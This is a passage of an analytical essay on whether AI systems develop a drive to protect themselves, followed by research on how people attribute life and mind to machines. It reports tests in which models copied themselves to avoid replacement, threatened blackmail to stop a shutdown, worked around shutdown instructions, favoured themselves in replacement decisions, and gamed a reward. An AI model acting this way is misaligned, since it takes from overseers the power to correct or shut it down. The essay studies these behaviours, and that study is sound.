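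Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it helps much with prediction, partly because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

The arithmetic of the coffee robot still holds despite these criticisms, because its goal, odds and drawbacks are explicit. But the critics show that nobody can assume those values for every intelligent machine, and that a request to stop can itself change the calculation. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than drop it but, once told to drop it, would rather obey. A machine that cared about people would have a further reason to obey, since an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm.

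### Hinton, Mitchell and Di Paolo

Quanta Magazine asked three scientists about a survival instinct in AI and got very different answers. Hinton had told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced, and that such systems "want to survive like we do". When Quanta asked him whether Claude has a survival instinct, he argued that survival follows as a subgoal from whatever people ask an agent to do.

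Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that people do not behave this way. Someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not gather all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop her. Mitchell is right, and her example counts against the idea that intelligence alone leads to such behaviour. But people who fetch coffee don't meet the last two premises, because they have many other goals and will usually give up the errand if somebody asks them to. A machine built with a single unconditional goal might meet them.

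Mitchell also thinks fluent language misleads people. Nobody worries that the video generator Sora will try to stay switched on until it finishes a video. However, Sora is a poor test of Hinton's claim because it does not make plans about the world or itself.

Di Paolo's objection is more fundamental. He told Quanta that an AI would care about its survival only if, like his imaginary robot, it had to maintain itself. Such a system would put its own existence ahead of any task. The essay concludes that self-preservation has to be the core goal and can never be a subgoal.

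But Hinton's machine protects itself only so that it can deliver the coffee, while Di Paolo's protects itself for its own sake. Suppose the coffee robot can deliver the cup only by crossing a flooded corridor, which will ruin its circuits just after it hands the cup over. Hinton's machine should cross, and Di Paolo's should refuse. If both somehow delivered the coffee and survived, only Di Paolo's would still have a reason to stay on.

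Di Paolo's point is therefore a good reply to Hinton's remark that machines want to survive as people do, but it does not answer Hinton's argument. Someone trying to switch off a robot halfway to the kitchen would face much the same problem with either kind of self-protection. A well-written conditional goal could remove the kind Hinton describes, but not the kind Di Paolo describes, because in Di Paolo's view no assigned task could come before the machine's own existence.

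### Shutdown and replacement tests

The copying that Hinton described resembles a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Apollo told a model to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. The model then read a company email saying it would be replaced because the company no longer wanted to pursue that goal, and it copied itself to the new server. Quanta objects that the model cared about its goal only because people had told it to. That is a fair criticism of how Hinton told the story, but his argument was about goals that people provide. The arithmetic predicts this result when a goal is unconditional, as Apollo's was. The test shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

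In a test that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story. The emails described the shutdown as a permanent erasure, and a worried colleague wrote about the model as if it were a friend about to die. Boudry is probably right that the setting encouraged the threat. But he concedes that even role-play of this kind would be dangerous in an agent with access to real email or a real bank account.

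Thorstad summarises a less dramatic test that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran on thirteen models. Partway through a list of maths problems, each model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

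The rates of resistance changed greatly with the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its work reduced its rate only to 67 per cent, while telling it that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2 per cent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting if the instructions also explained how to comply, or if the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

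That last result is hard to explain if the models wanted to survive, since the prospect of being wiped and replaced should have made them resist more. It is easier to explain if they treated solving the maths problems as their most important instruction. Thorstad notes that the test involved no serious harm, that it was a single study of one task, and that stubborn resistance was mostly limited to one model. These are good reasons not to infer that future machines will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Still, people often give an agent a task without saying what to do if somebody interrupts it, and under those conditions three leading models usually kept working.

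Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested what models recommend when the decision is whether to replace them. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better on average. Each model considered every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommended both keeping the current system when it played that system and switching when it played the replacement.

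Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 3.5 per cent, and a fast version of Grok 4 the highest, 77.7 per cent. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25 per cent, but it would also recommend against itself in both roles 25 per cent of the time, which the models almost never did. When playing the old system, models often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when playing the new one. They did this most when the difference in scores was small.

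The team also added sentences to the instructions for two versions of the model Qwen3-30B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first.

| Added to the instructions | Direct version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| You are honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| A competitor will answer too, for comparison | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
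| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

With no added sentence, the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so some of the smaller differences in its column may be due to chance. But a direct instruction to accept replacement clearly helped both versions. The drop after "This is an evaluation" is less reassuring, because a model that behaves better when told it is being tested may behave worse in real use.

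This test probably does not measure a wish to survive. A barrister who argues for whichever side hires her would score 100 per cent, even though she has nothing to lose. Migliarini and colleagues accept that they measured choices rather than motives. The result also does not follow from the convergence argument, at least if both systems would have the same task. A machine that cared only about the task should let a better successor replace it, just as the coffee robot should hand over the cup to a faster robot. In Apollo's test, by contrast, the successor would have had a different goal.

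A low rate can be misleading too. When the team used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some that scored worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89 per cent of the time, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent of the time, although Claude had the stronger scores. That looks more like a preference for its own developer's models than self-protection. Models released since then may behave differently.

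### Harm without a survival motive

A machine could do harm without protecting itself. Omohundro's chess robot might gain from breaking into other machines even if nobody tried to switch it off, because extra computing power would help it play better. Thorstad's question about tumours comes from an example by Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of untried drugs. Its own survival plays no part in the plan.

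Thorstad also mentions a much simpler agent that was rewarded for having as few dry tomatoes in view as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. This was harmless, but the agent earned its reward while failing at its job, and it did so without any wish to survive. Even if an engineer removed all self-protection from an agent, they would still have to worry about what else it might do to finish its task.

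### Whether competition could breed self-protection

Machines might also come to protect themselves without working out that they need to. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection already applies to AI. *The Selfish Machine* bases his case on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: AI systems vary, later versions inherit traits from earlier ones, and some versions spread while others disappear. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that are deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality, because people will hand more and more decisions to whichever agents win.

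Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that dog breeding does too, and that it matters who does the selecting. Like dog breeders, AI companies select against aggression, and they try to correct chatbots that behave dangerously. Boudry and Friederich count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. They also argue that competition need not make products dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash.

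This reply depends on whether resisting shutdown makes an agent more or less likely to be removed. Suppose a company runs equal numbers of two kinds of agent, one of which sometimes avoids being shut down. Each week the company shuts down 10 per cent of the compliant agents but only 5 per cent of the resistant ones, and replaces the losses with copies of whatever is still running. After 20 weeks, about three-quarters of the agents will be resistant, although nobody wanted this. If the company instead learns to recognise resistance and shuts down 30 per cent of the resistant agents each week, they will make up less than 1 per cent of the total after 20 weeks.

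Domestication therefore works against self-protection only if people can see the behaviour. Passengers can see that a plane has crashed, but a company may not notice that an agent has quietly avoided a shutdown. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Migliarini and colleagues similarly warn developers not to train models to score well on their test, because this could hide the behaviour without removing its cause.

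Thousands of years of breeding have not removed the survival instinct from cattle and sheep, which still struggle when someone tries to kill them. Boudry thinks it should be easier to keep this instinct out of machines, because they have no wild ancestor that had it. That is true of the hardware, but language models learned from text written by people who did not want to die, and Boudry explains the blackmail in the test as an imitation of how such people behave. Developers may therefore be trying to remove something similar from these models, even if it is only a habit of writing as those people do.

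Boudry agrees with Hendrycks about one kind of case, in which people let AI systems copy themselves and compete without supervision. Selection would then favour the systems that are hardest to switch off. He compares this to domestic animals going feral, and thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI.

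## How people connect thinking with being alive

Several earlier arguments relied on claims about ordinary people. Pinker thought that people project the psychology of aggressive primates onto machines when they tell stories about robot takeovers, and Mitchell thinks that fluent language misleads people about AI. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying how people decide what is alive and what has a mind. Their experiments show how far people treat thinking and living as one thing.

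### Movement that looks alive

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with a door. They asked one group of 34 simply to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually as people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) lists pursuit, conflict, fear and escape among the things viewers see in the film.

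People can see even a single moving dot as alive. In 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman found that a dot seemed more alive when it changed speed and direction at the same moment, and that larger changes made the impression stronger. A billiard ball changes its motion this way only when something hits it, so a dot that does so in empty space seems to have moved itself. In 2010, Tao Gao and colleagues found that small darts moving at random looked like a pack of hunters if they always pointed at the same disc.

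Freire and colleagues describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's evolutionary explanation for such impressions. Someone who mistakes a bush in the wind for a predator loses a few seconds, but someone who mistakes a predator for a bush may die. Natural selection would therefore favour people who often make the harmless mistake. This plausibly explains why people notice possible agents, but not why they would still believe in them after a closer look. The triangles seemed alive to Heider and Simmel's students, who presumably knew that drawn shapes are not alive.

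Adults' considered judgments about life are not entirely reliable either. Rissman and Liu note in *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid* that people are slower and less accurate at judging that a petunia is alive than that a tiger is. Movement does not seem to be the only cue, because people also find it harder to classify caves and oceans as non-living than slippers and bicycles, and a cave moves less than a bicycle. Knowing that people made an object seems to make it easier to classify as non-living. A robot that moves by itself therefore gives conflicting cues, because it is obviously an artefact but behaves like an animal.

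### What children say about robots and voice assistants

In the 1920s Jean Piaget asked Swiss children which things were alive. He concluded that young children count almost anything active as alive, then anything that moves, then only what moves by itself, such as the sun or the wind. At about eleven they reach the adult view that only animals and plants are alive. He called the earlier way of thinking animism.

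Later researchers have often found that children learn the difference sooner, but they disagree about when. Some put it at four or five, while others have found nine- and ten-year-olds who did not reliably classify plants as living. Part of the disagreement is probably about plants rather than life in general, since even three-year-olds tend to classify animals correctly.

Robots are harder for young children to classify. Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023), in *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots*, showed 44 three-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds short videos of two robots. Nao has a head, arms and legs, while Dash is a round blue machine that rolls and has one eye. The children had to choose whether something biological, such as a heart, or something mechanical, such as gears, belonged inside each robot. The three-year-olds chose the mechanical part about half the time, as if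 guessing. The five-year-olds chose it about 80 per cent of the time.

Goldman and colleagues also asked directly whether each thing was alive. Of the five-year-olds, 93 per cent said an animal was alive, and 84 per cent said a household device, such as an espresso maker, was not. But they were split almost evenly about both robots. Children who put gears inside Nao were no less likely to call it alive. Either these children think something with gears can be alive, or many of them were unsure and guessed. A single yes-or-no question cannot distinguish between these explanations.

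The five-year-olds usually denied that the robot Dash could think, feel or talk, yet about half of them said it was alive. They were split on whether Nao, a humanoid robot, could do these things and on whether it was alive. So a human shape affected their answers about a robot's mind more clearly than their answers about whether it was alive. In *Between living and nonliving*, Kim, Yi and Lee (2019) studied 120 children aged three to five and found that the cues children use to judge whether something is alive change with age. The four-year-olds considered whether a humanoid robot could move, much as Piaget would have expected, although he thought children reasoned this way at a later age.

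Older children tend to think that something can be intelligent without being alive. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) reviews earlier research which found that children consider voice assistants intelligent and able to form friendships, but also say they are not alive and cannot breathe.

For *The minds of machines* (2023), Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir showed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 videos of Nao, the voice assistant Alexa and the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba. Alexa talks but does not move, while Roomba moves but does not talk. The children rated what each machine could do from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

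Children's average ratings for thinking and other mental abilities were 1.19 for Nao, 1.06 for Alexa and 0.66 for Roomba. For hunger, pain, fear and similar experiences, Nao got 0.83 and Roomba 0.35, and Alexa did not differ reliably from Roomba. Alexa's ability to talk may have made it seem cleverer than the vacuum cleaner without making it seem more able to suffer. The children's answers about hunger were also much more closely related to their answers about pain and fear than to their answers about thinking. Children who attribute a living body's needs to a machine are apparently not just rating it highly on everything.

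These beliefs weaken with age. Ratings of mental abilities fell by about 0.16 with each year of age, or more than a full point between ages 4 and 11. The children also heard that someone had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and had to say whether it could choose to do otherwise. Overall, 57 per cent said it could, and the results for the other machines were similar. The odds of this answer fell by 37 per cent with each year of age, so if half of seven-year-olds gave it, about 39 per cent of eight-year-olds would.

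Yet older children were more likely to say that Roomba did its programmed job "on purpose". Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the children may have meant "by design". If so, the older children were close to distinguishing functional from autonomous agency, since they thought that Roomba cleans the bedroom for a purpose but does not choose that purpose.

The children also said it was wrong to hit or shout at any of the machines, with average ratings of about 1.9 out of 3, but they did not necessarily think the machines could be hurt. Duke University's second article about the study quotes a ten-year-old who said that shouting might break the microphone, and another who said the robot would "feel really sad". A child can want to protect something because it is alive, has feelings or belongs to someone.

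Studies have found different effects of experience with machines. Flanagan and colleagues found that prior exposure made no significant difference. *Mental state attribution to educational robots* (2023) reports that primary-school children who had worked with robots attributed more mental qualities to them. Goldman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three-year-olds attributed fewer biological properties to a small talking robot after talking with it. Contact may make a robot seem both cleverer and less like an animal, which would reconcile the last two findings, but this is only a guess because the studies used different robots and children of different ages.

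Chatbots that use large language models are newer, and the research on them is less settled. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, found that children often explain a chatbot's technical failures by attributing human states to it, such as being tired or upset. Children in the stage that Piaget placed between about ages two and seven did not recognise the limits described in a chatbot's disclaimers, while some older children did. A notice such as "I am only a computer program" may therefore be least useful to younger children, who need it most.

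### A category between living and non-living

Some researchers think that children are developing a new category for such machines. Peter Kahn and colleagues proposed this in 2012, after children aged 9 to 15 played with a humanoid robot called Robovie. An adult interrupted the game and put Robovie in a cupboard, although it protested that this was unfair. Some children later described the robot as in between living and not living. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* suggests that the category now extends to voice assistants and may change further as more machines have personalities.

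Ignorance does not fully explain these answers. *Exploring children’s exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life* cites an experiment in which children placed a robot somewhere between a human and a computer even after researchers told them it lacked human psychological capacities.

But a position halfway along a scale is weak evidence for a category. Someone might place a lifelike doll between a person and a stone without believing that dolls are a third kind of being. About half of Goldman's five-year-olds said that the robots were alive and half said that they were not, but this split does not support the proposal either, because the children did not have the option of answering "in between".

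A simpler explanation is that children judge each feature separately. A child who says that Alexa is clever but can't breathe may think that Alexa is a clever machine. She would be contradicting herself only if cleverness depends on being alive, and Jaeger and Turing would disagree about whether it does.

Researchers could test the proposal by telling children that one talking machine has an invented property, such as having "omats" inside. If children have a real category for talking machines, they should expect other talking machines to have omats too, but not expect this of people or toasters. Without such evidence, the new category reasonably describes how some children talk, but it is not yet clear that they use it to think about machines.

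### How adults divide up the mind

In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the mental capacities of thirteen characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience (capacities such as hunger, fear and pain) and agency (capacities such as self-control, memory and planning). People rated the baby high in experience and low in agency, and God the reverse. They rated the robot's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, but its experience about the same as the dead woman's.

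The people in this study had no trouble imagining an agent that could plan but not feel hunger. The result for God also suggests that people don't think this way only about machines, since many people believed in a powerful agent without a living body long before computers existed.

Other psychologists divide the mind differently. Kara Weisman and colleagues argued in 2017 for three dimensions, which they called body, heart and mind. Body includes hunger and pain, heart includes emotions and moral capacities, and mind includes perceiving, remembering and pursuing goals. Adults shown a picture of a humanoid robot credited it with abilities from the mind group but not from the other two. Other models have one dimension or five.

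In 2025, Chen, Kim and colleagues applied the three-part scheme to language models in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*. They asked 470 American adults without expertise in AI to rate language models on forty capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The average rating was 4.68 for mind capacities, 2.63 for heart and 1.66 for body.

How the capacities were grouped is more revealing than the averages. "Working toward a goal" and "making choices" belong to the mind group, along with remembering and having intelligence. "Having intentions", "having desires" and "having free will" belong to the body group, along with getting hungry and tired. People who had never heard of autopoiesis seem to connect wanting something, but not pursuing a goal, with having a living body. This is close to the enactive distinction between a system with its own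 goals and one that works toward goals given by others. But the groups came largely from Weisman's earlier ratings of a range of beings, and most things that have desires also get hungry, so the pattern may reflect the beings people have met so far rather than a belief that desires require a body.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) compared real AI systems with familiar things. Each of 975 Americans rated 13 of 26 entities on scales from 0 to 100. The agency ratings covered how well an entity could plan and pursue goals, and how much self-control it had. The experience ratings covered how far it could feel physical or emotional pain and pleasure.

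People rated a rock 4 for agency and an adult human 94. The fourteen AI systems scored between 22 and 39, above a hard drive but below an ant. The systems' scores for experience were lower, from 5 for Roomba to 17 for Jennie, a robot puppy that keeps people company. People rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's.

The differences between the machines are the best evidence that adults separate experience, the ability to feel, from agency, the ability to plan. Jennie scored highest of the AI systems for experience and lowest for agency. Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy, scored highest for agency, followed by other systems including AlphaZero. A machine seemed more able to feel if it looked like a living animal, and better able to plan if it played a difficult game. A corporation, which is also not alive, scored higher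 for agency than any of the AI systems.

The exact positions are less informative, because participants saw only a picture and two sentences about each entity. They gave ants more agency than chickens, possibly because the ant's description mentioned building nests and defending the colony, while the chicken's mentioned laying eggs. The 2007 and 2025 results also don't show that people have come to see robots as less capable, because the two studies used different machines, descriptions and questions.

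### Surveys about feelings in AI

Opinion surveys have asked more directly whether AI systems feel anything, and the answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question. The best-known series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which tracks Americans' attitudes to different kinds of AI. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) describe a supplement from May to July 2023 that covered sentience and particular AI systems. The AIMS questions defined sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences.

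In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences to estimate probabilities about subjective experience in AI (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives the world and feels things such as pain. A 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming let people attribute some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT rather than answer yes or no.

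| Question, in short | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT sentient? | US adults | 10% said yes |
| Are any existing robots or AIs sentient? | US adults | 20% said yes |
| How likely is it that an AI has subjective experience now? | US adults | Median 5% |
| The same | AI researchers | Median 1% |
| How much conscious experience does ChatGPT have? | US adults | About two-thirds allowed some |

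The shares range from a tenth to two-thirds, but the answers need not conflict. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that ChatGPT feels something could say no to the first question and still move a slider slightly above zero. The same opinions could therefore lead to headlines that most people believe chatbots are conscious or that hardly anyone does.

People think AI systems are more likely to have subjective experience in the future than now. The public's median estimate of the probability rose to 30 per cent for 2034 and 60 per cent for 2100, while the researchers' medians were 25 and 70 per cent. The public's median estimate of the chance that no AI ever will was 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among researchers. Most people are therefore at least unsure that feeling requires biological life. All these answers are from 2024 or earlier, before most people had seen an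 AI agent work on its own for hours.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the United States. One exception is a comparison by Nicolas Spatola and colleagues, summarised by Freire and colleagues. Participants saw examples of people interacting with robots and judged how plausible it was to say that the robot thinks, has emotions or has a spirit. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs were more willing to say that the robot thinks, but not that it has emotions. Among Western participants, animistic beliefs were linked to attributing emotions to the robot, but not thinking. The result suggests that a belief in spirits can affect different parts of people's idea of a mind in different places, but it does not mean that either group attributes more to robots overall.

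### Whether talking makes a machine seem to have a mind

Descartes thought that using words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could do it. Language models now do it well enough to cast doubt on his test. People normally meet fluent conversation only in other people, so they have good reason to connect it with thought. Freire and colleagues expect people to keep making this connection even when they know they are talking to a program, and call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud.

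The effect is older than language models. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements back into questions, and was dismayed by how readily users treated it as if it understood them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think language models are different because the impression of talking to someone lasts, whereas with ELIZA it soon disappears. Freire and colleagues reply that an impression is not necessarily more accurate because it lasts longer. They are right that persistence alone proves little, but a machine that keeps answering new questions sensibly provides better evidence of intelligence than ELIZA could.

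Experiments give some support to the claim that people attribute more of a mind to things that use language. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading three short prompts with its replies than they had before. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. Using it may have changed their minds, or people who already saw it as more conscious may have enjoyed talking to it more.

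Some judgments depend more on other things than on language. In Ladak and colleagues' own study, participants attributed less agency to ChatGPT and two other chatbots than to AlphaZero, which does not use language. However, the participants did not talk to any of the systems. They compared descriptions of chatbots with a description of a chess and Go champion, so the study is better evidence of how much people value the ability to converse than of how conversation affects them.

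What people hear about a machine can also affect which capacities they think it has. Chen, Kim and colleagues showed some participants a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as companions and claimed that talking to one is like talking to a close friend. These participants then gave the models an average rating of 3.37 across forty capacities, compared with 2.89 from participants who saw no video. Videos that presented the models as machines or as tools made no clear difference. The companion video had a similar effect on all three groups of capacities, so it did more than make the models seem sociable. Some participants may have repeated what they had just heard without believing it, and the study did not test whether the effect lasted.

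### Separate ideas that influence each other

A person who curses a printer for hating her does not usually think that printers feel hatred. She might similarly rate a chatbot 5 for "knowing things" because that is a natural way to describe what it does, just as the person playing the chess computer in Dennett's example says that it wants to win. Some researchers conclude that people can attribute mental states to robots without taking any position on whether those states are real. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) finds it unclear how people could do this. It distinguishes whether people think robots have minds from which mental states they ascribe to them. Most rating scales measure only the latter.

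Researchers very rarely ask adults outright whether an AI system is alive. They ask instead about hunger, pain or consciousness, which are related to life but distinct from it. A religious believer, for instance, may think that God is conscious without thinking that God has a metabolism. The best direct evidence on whether people think AI is alive comes from children, and the youngest may not have understood the question as adults would.

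Even with these limits, the evidence suggests that people don't treat intelligence, agency and life as inseparable. From middle childhood, most people seem willing to call a machine clever while denying that it is alive or can suffer. They connect life much more closely with feeling than with thinking. They readily grant machines one part of agency, working towards goals, but are much more reluctant to say that a machine has desires or free will. On this point ordinary opinion is closer to Seth, who separates intelligence from feeling, than to Jaeger.

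But many people do connect intelligence with subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI would need subjective experience to do various tasks as well as a human. Most of the public thought it would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no task on the list for which most of the AI researchers thought so.

The public's view could change considerably. Someone who believes that only a being with feelings could be a good therapist, and then meets an excellent artificial one, must either give up that belief or conclude that the machine has feelings.

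## Whether these intuitions distort judgments of AI risk

It may be a mistake to assume that a good artificial therapist must have feelings, but that assumption need not make anyone afraid. Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, thinks a similar mistake does make people afraid of AI. In a 2020 Los Angeles Times article, *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, she argued that the fear of a machine takeover comes from the human mind and not from AI itself. If she is right, public alarm is poor evidence that AI is dangerous. But intuitions about life and mind could also make people too relaxed about AI.

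### Berent's explanation of the fear

People told stories about artefacts that turn on their makers long before anyone built a computer. In Jewish legend, magic brings a clay figure called the golem to life, and it rebels. Frankenstein's monster rebels too. AI cannot have caused the fear in these stories, so Berent looks for the cause in the people who tell them. Her argument has roughly five steps:

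1. People expect an object, such as a ball, to move only when something touches it. They expect a person to move because of what she believes and wants.
2. These two ways of explaining movement lead people to feel that minds are not physical, and that thinking, animacy and agency go together.
3. A thinking artefact breaks this expectation, because it is made of metal and plastic but acts on information.
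4. People find the conflict uncomfortable. Instead of accepting that matter can think, they attribute an immaterial mind and agency to the machine.
5. This mixture of matter and mind frightens them, and they take their own fear as a sign that the machine is hostile.

The old stories are weak evidence for Berent's explanation that people find the combination of matter and mind frightening in itself. Rebellion makes a better story than obedience, so storytellers have a reason to make artefacts rebel whether or not thinking matter disturbs anyone. Children are fond of Pinocchio, who is a thinking piece of wood. The golem is strong and out of control, which would be frightening in a human servant too, so its story doesn't show that the combination itself frightens people.

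### What her experiments test

Berent's experiments are mostly about the second step. In one task, participants imagine an exact copy of a person's body and say which of her traits the copy would have. In another, they say which of her traits would survive her death. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* reports that people thought knowledge and beliefs were less likely than other traits to appear in the copy, but more likely to survive death. According to *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, people expect the copy to have the person's scar but not her knowledge. If thoughts depend on the brain, the copy would have her knowledge and beliefs, and they would not survive her death. Psychologists call this tendency to treat the mind as separate from the body intuitive dualism.

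The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed that dualism comes from a clash between people's understanding of objects and their ability to work out what others are thinking. If so, people who find it harder to work out others' thoughts should be less dualist. Berent and Rachel Theodore tested this in 2022 by comparing autistic people, who tend to score lower on tests of this ability, with neurotypical people. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* reports that the autistic participants were more likely to expect the copy to have the person's thoughts, and did not expect the thoughts to survive death. This fits Bloom's proposal, but the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as their religious beliefs.

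Many people reject dualism when asked about it directly. In *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, Berent and Sansiveri (2025) looked for it in reaction times instead. Participants saw two labels on a screen, such as "body" and "object", followed by a word such as "leg" or "chair". They pressed one key if the word fitted either label and another if it fitted neither. People usually do this faster when the two labels seem to belong together. In the first experiment, 32 students were faster and more accurate when "body" appeared with "object" than when it appeared with "stuff", meaning things like sand and water. The choice between "object" and "stuff" made no difference for "mind". In later experiments, participants did better when "mind" appeared with "airy" than with "solid", even if they explicitly rejected dualism.

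A person can therefore believe that the brain does all her thinking and still associate thoughts with air. But an association between words is weaker than a belief. English speakers talk about airy notions and lofty ideas, and this habit alone may speed up their answers.

None of these experiments involved a machine. They support the claim that people separate minds from bodies, but they do not test whether a thinking artefact makes people uncomfortable, whether people attribute a mind to it to relieve the discomfort, or whether doing so frightens them. Berent and Sansiveri cite evidence that dualism affects other practical judgments. Educated adults think that a person's depression is more likely to be innate if it shows up in the brain than if it shows up in how fast she responds on a test. Dualism could plausibly affect judgments about AI too, but somebody would have to test this.

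The afterlife results also fit poorly with Berent's second step. People who expect thoughts to survive death accept that a mind can exist without a living body. Berent could answer that by animacy she means the ability to move by oneself, which ghosts have in most stories, rather than having a metabolism. But someone who can imagine a mind without a body might not be very shocked by a mind in a machine. The adults in the rating studies seemed comfortable calling a machine clever while denying that it could feel pain.

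### What has changed since 2020

Berent's essay also argued that takeover scenarios were "nowhere in sight" because AI was so weak. She took some of her examples from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, prominent critics of AI. When someone asked Apple's assistant Siri for restaurants that were not McDonald's, it listed the local McDonald's. AI could also fail to recognise a familiar thing in an unfamiliar place, such as a baby on a motorway. She wrote that if a Tesla could not reliably avoid an unfamiliar obstacle, it was hard to see how it would take the initiative to hijack the car.

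This part of the essay is now badly out of date. AI systems have worked out the rules of games without being told them and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They have also shown more initiative than Berent expected. Some models have resisted being shut down or replaced, although only in artificial tests whose instructions often encouraged this. But some of her criticism still applies. The research agents that abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests lacked something like common sense.

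Berent's psychological explanation is about people, so improvements in AI do not refute it, but it is less needed now than it was in 2020. Back then, she could argue that people feared AI without good evidence, so the fear must have come from somewhere else. Today a person might fear AI because she has read about the shutdown tests, which would explain her fear without the golem, even if her fear is excessive.

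### Autonomy, sentience and perceived harm

Berent's third, fourth and fifth steps predict how people will react to a machine that seems to have a mind. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults that tested something close to these predictions. Everyone read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the first experiment, half read that Corion was autonomous, in the everyday sense of choosing without outside direction. For example, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The others read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until somebody needed it.

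The description did not mention feelings, but people who read about the autonomous Corion rated its sentience, meaning its ability to feel pain or perceive with its senses, about 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 than the other group did. The gap between the two groups' averages was 1.30 standard deviations (d = 1.30), which means that a random person from the autonomy group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 82 per cent of the time.

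People in the autonomy group also thought that AI in general was more likely to harm them, other people and future generations. This effect was much smaller (d = 0.28), so the autonomy group would score higher in the same comparison only about 58 per cent of the time.

The second experiment varied sentience instead. Some participants read that Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and others read that it felt nothing. Those who read about the sentient Corion also thought it more autonomous (d = 1.64), although it was not described that way. When people know only that a machine feels, they seem to assume that it also chooses its own goals. Berent's argument depends partly on people making this inference.

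In the last two experiments, participants learned both whether the Corion was autonomous and whether it had feelings. Some read about one that was autonomous but felt nothing, and others about one that had feelings but no autonomy. The fourth experiment repeated the third with about twice as many people and without the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they had confused anyone.

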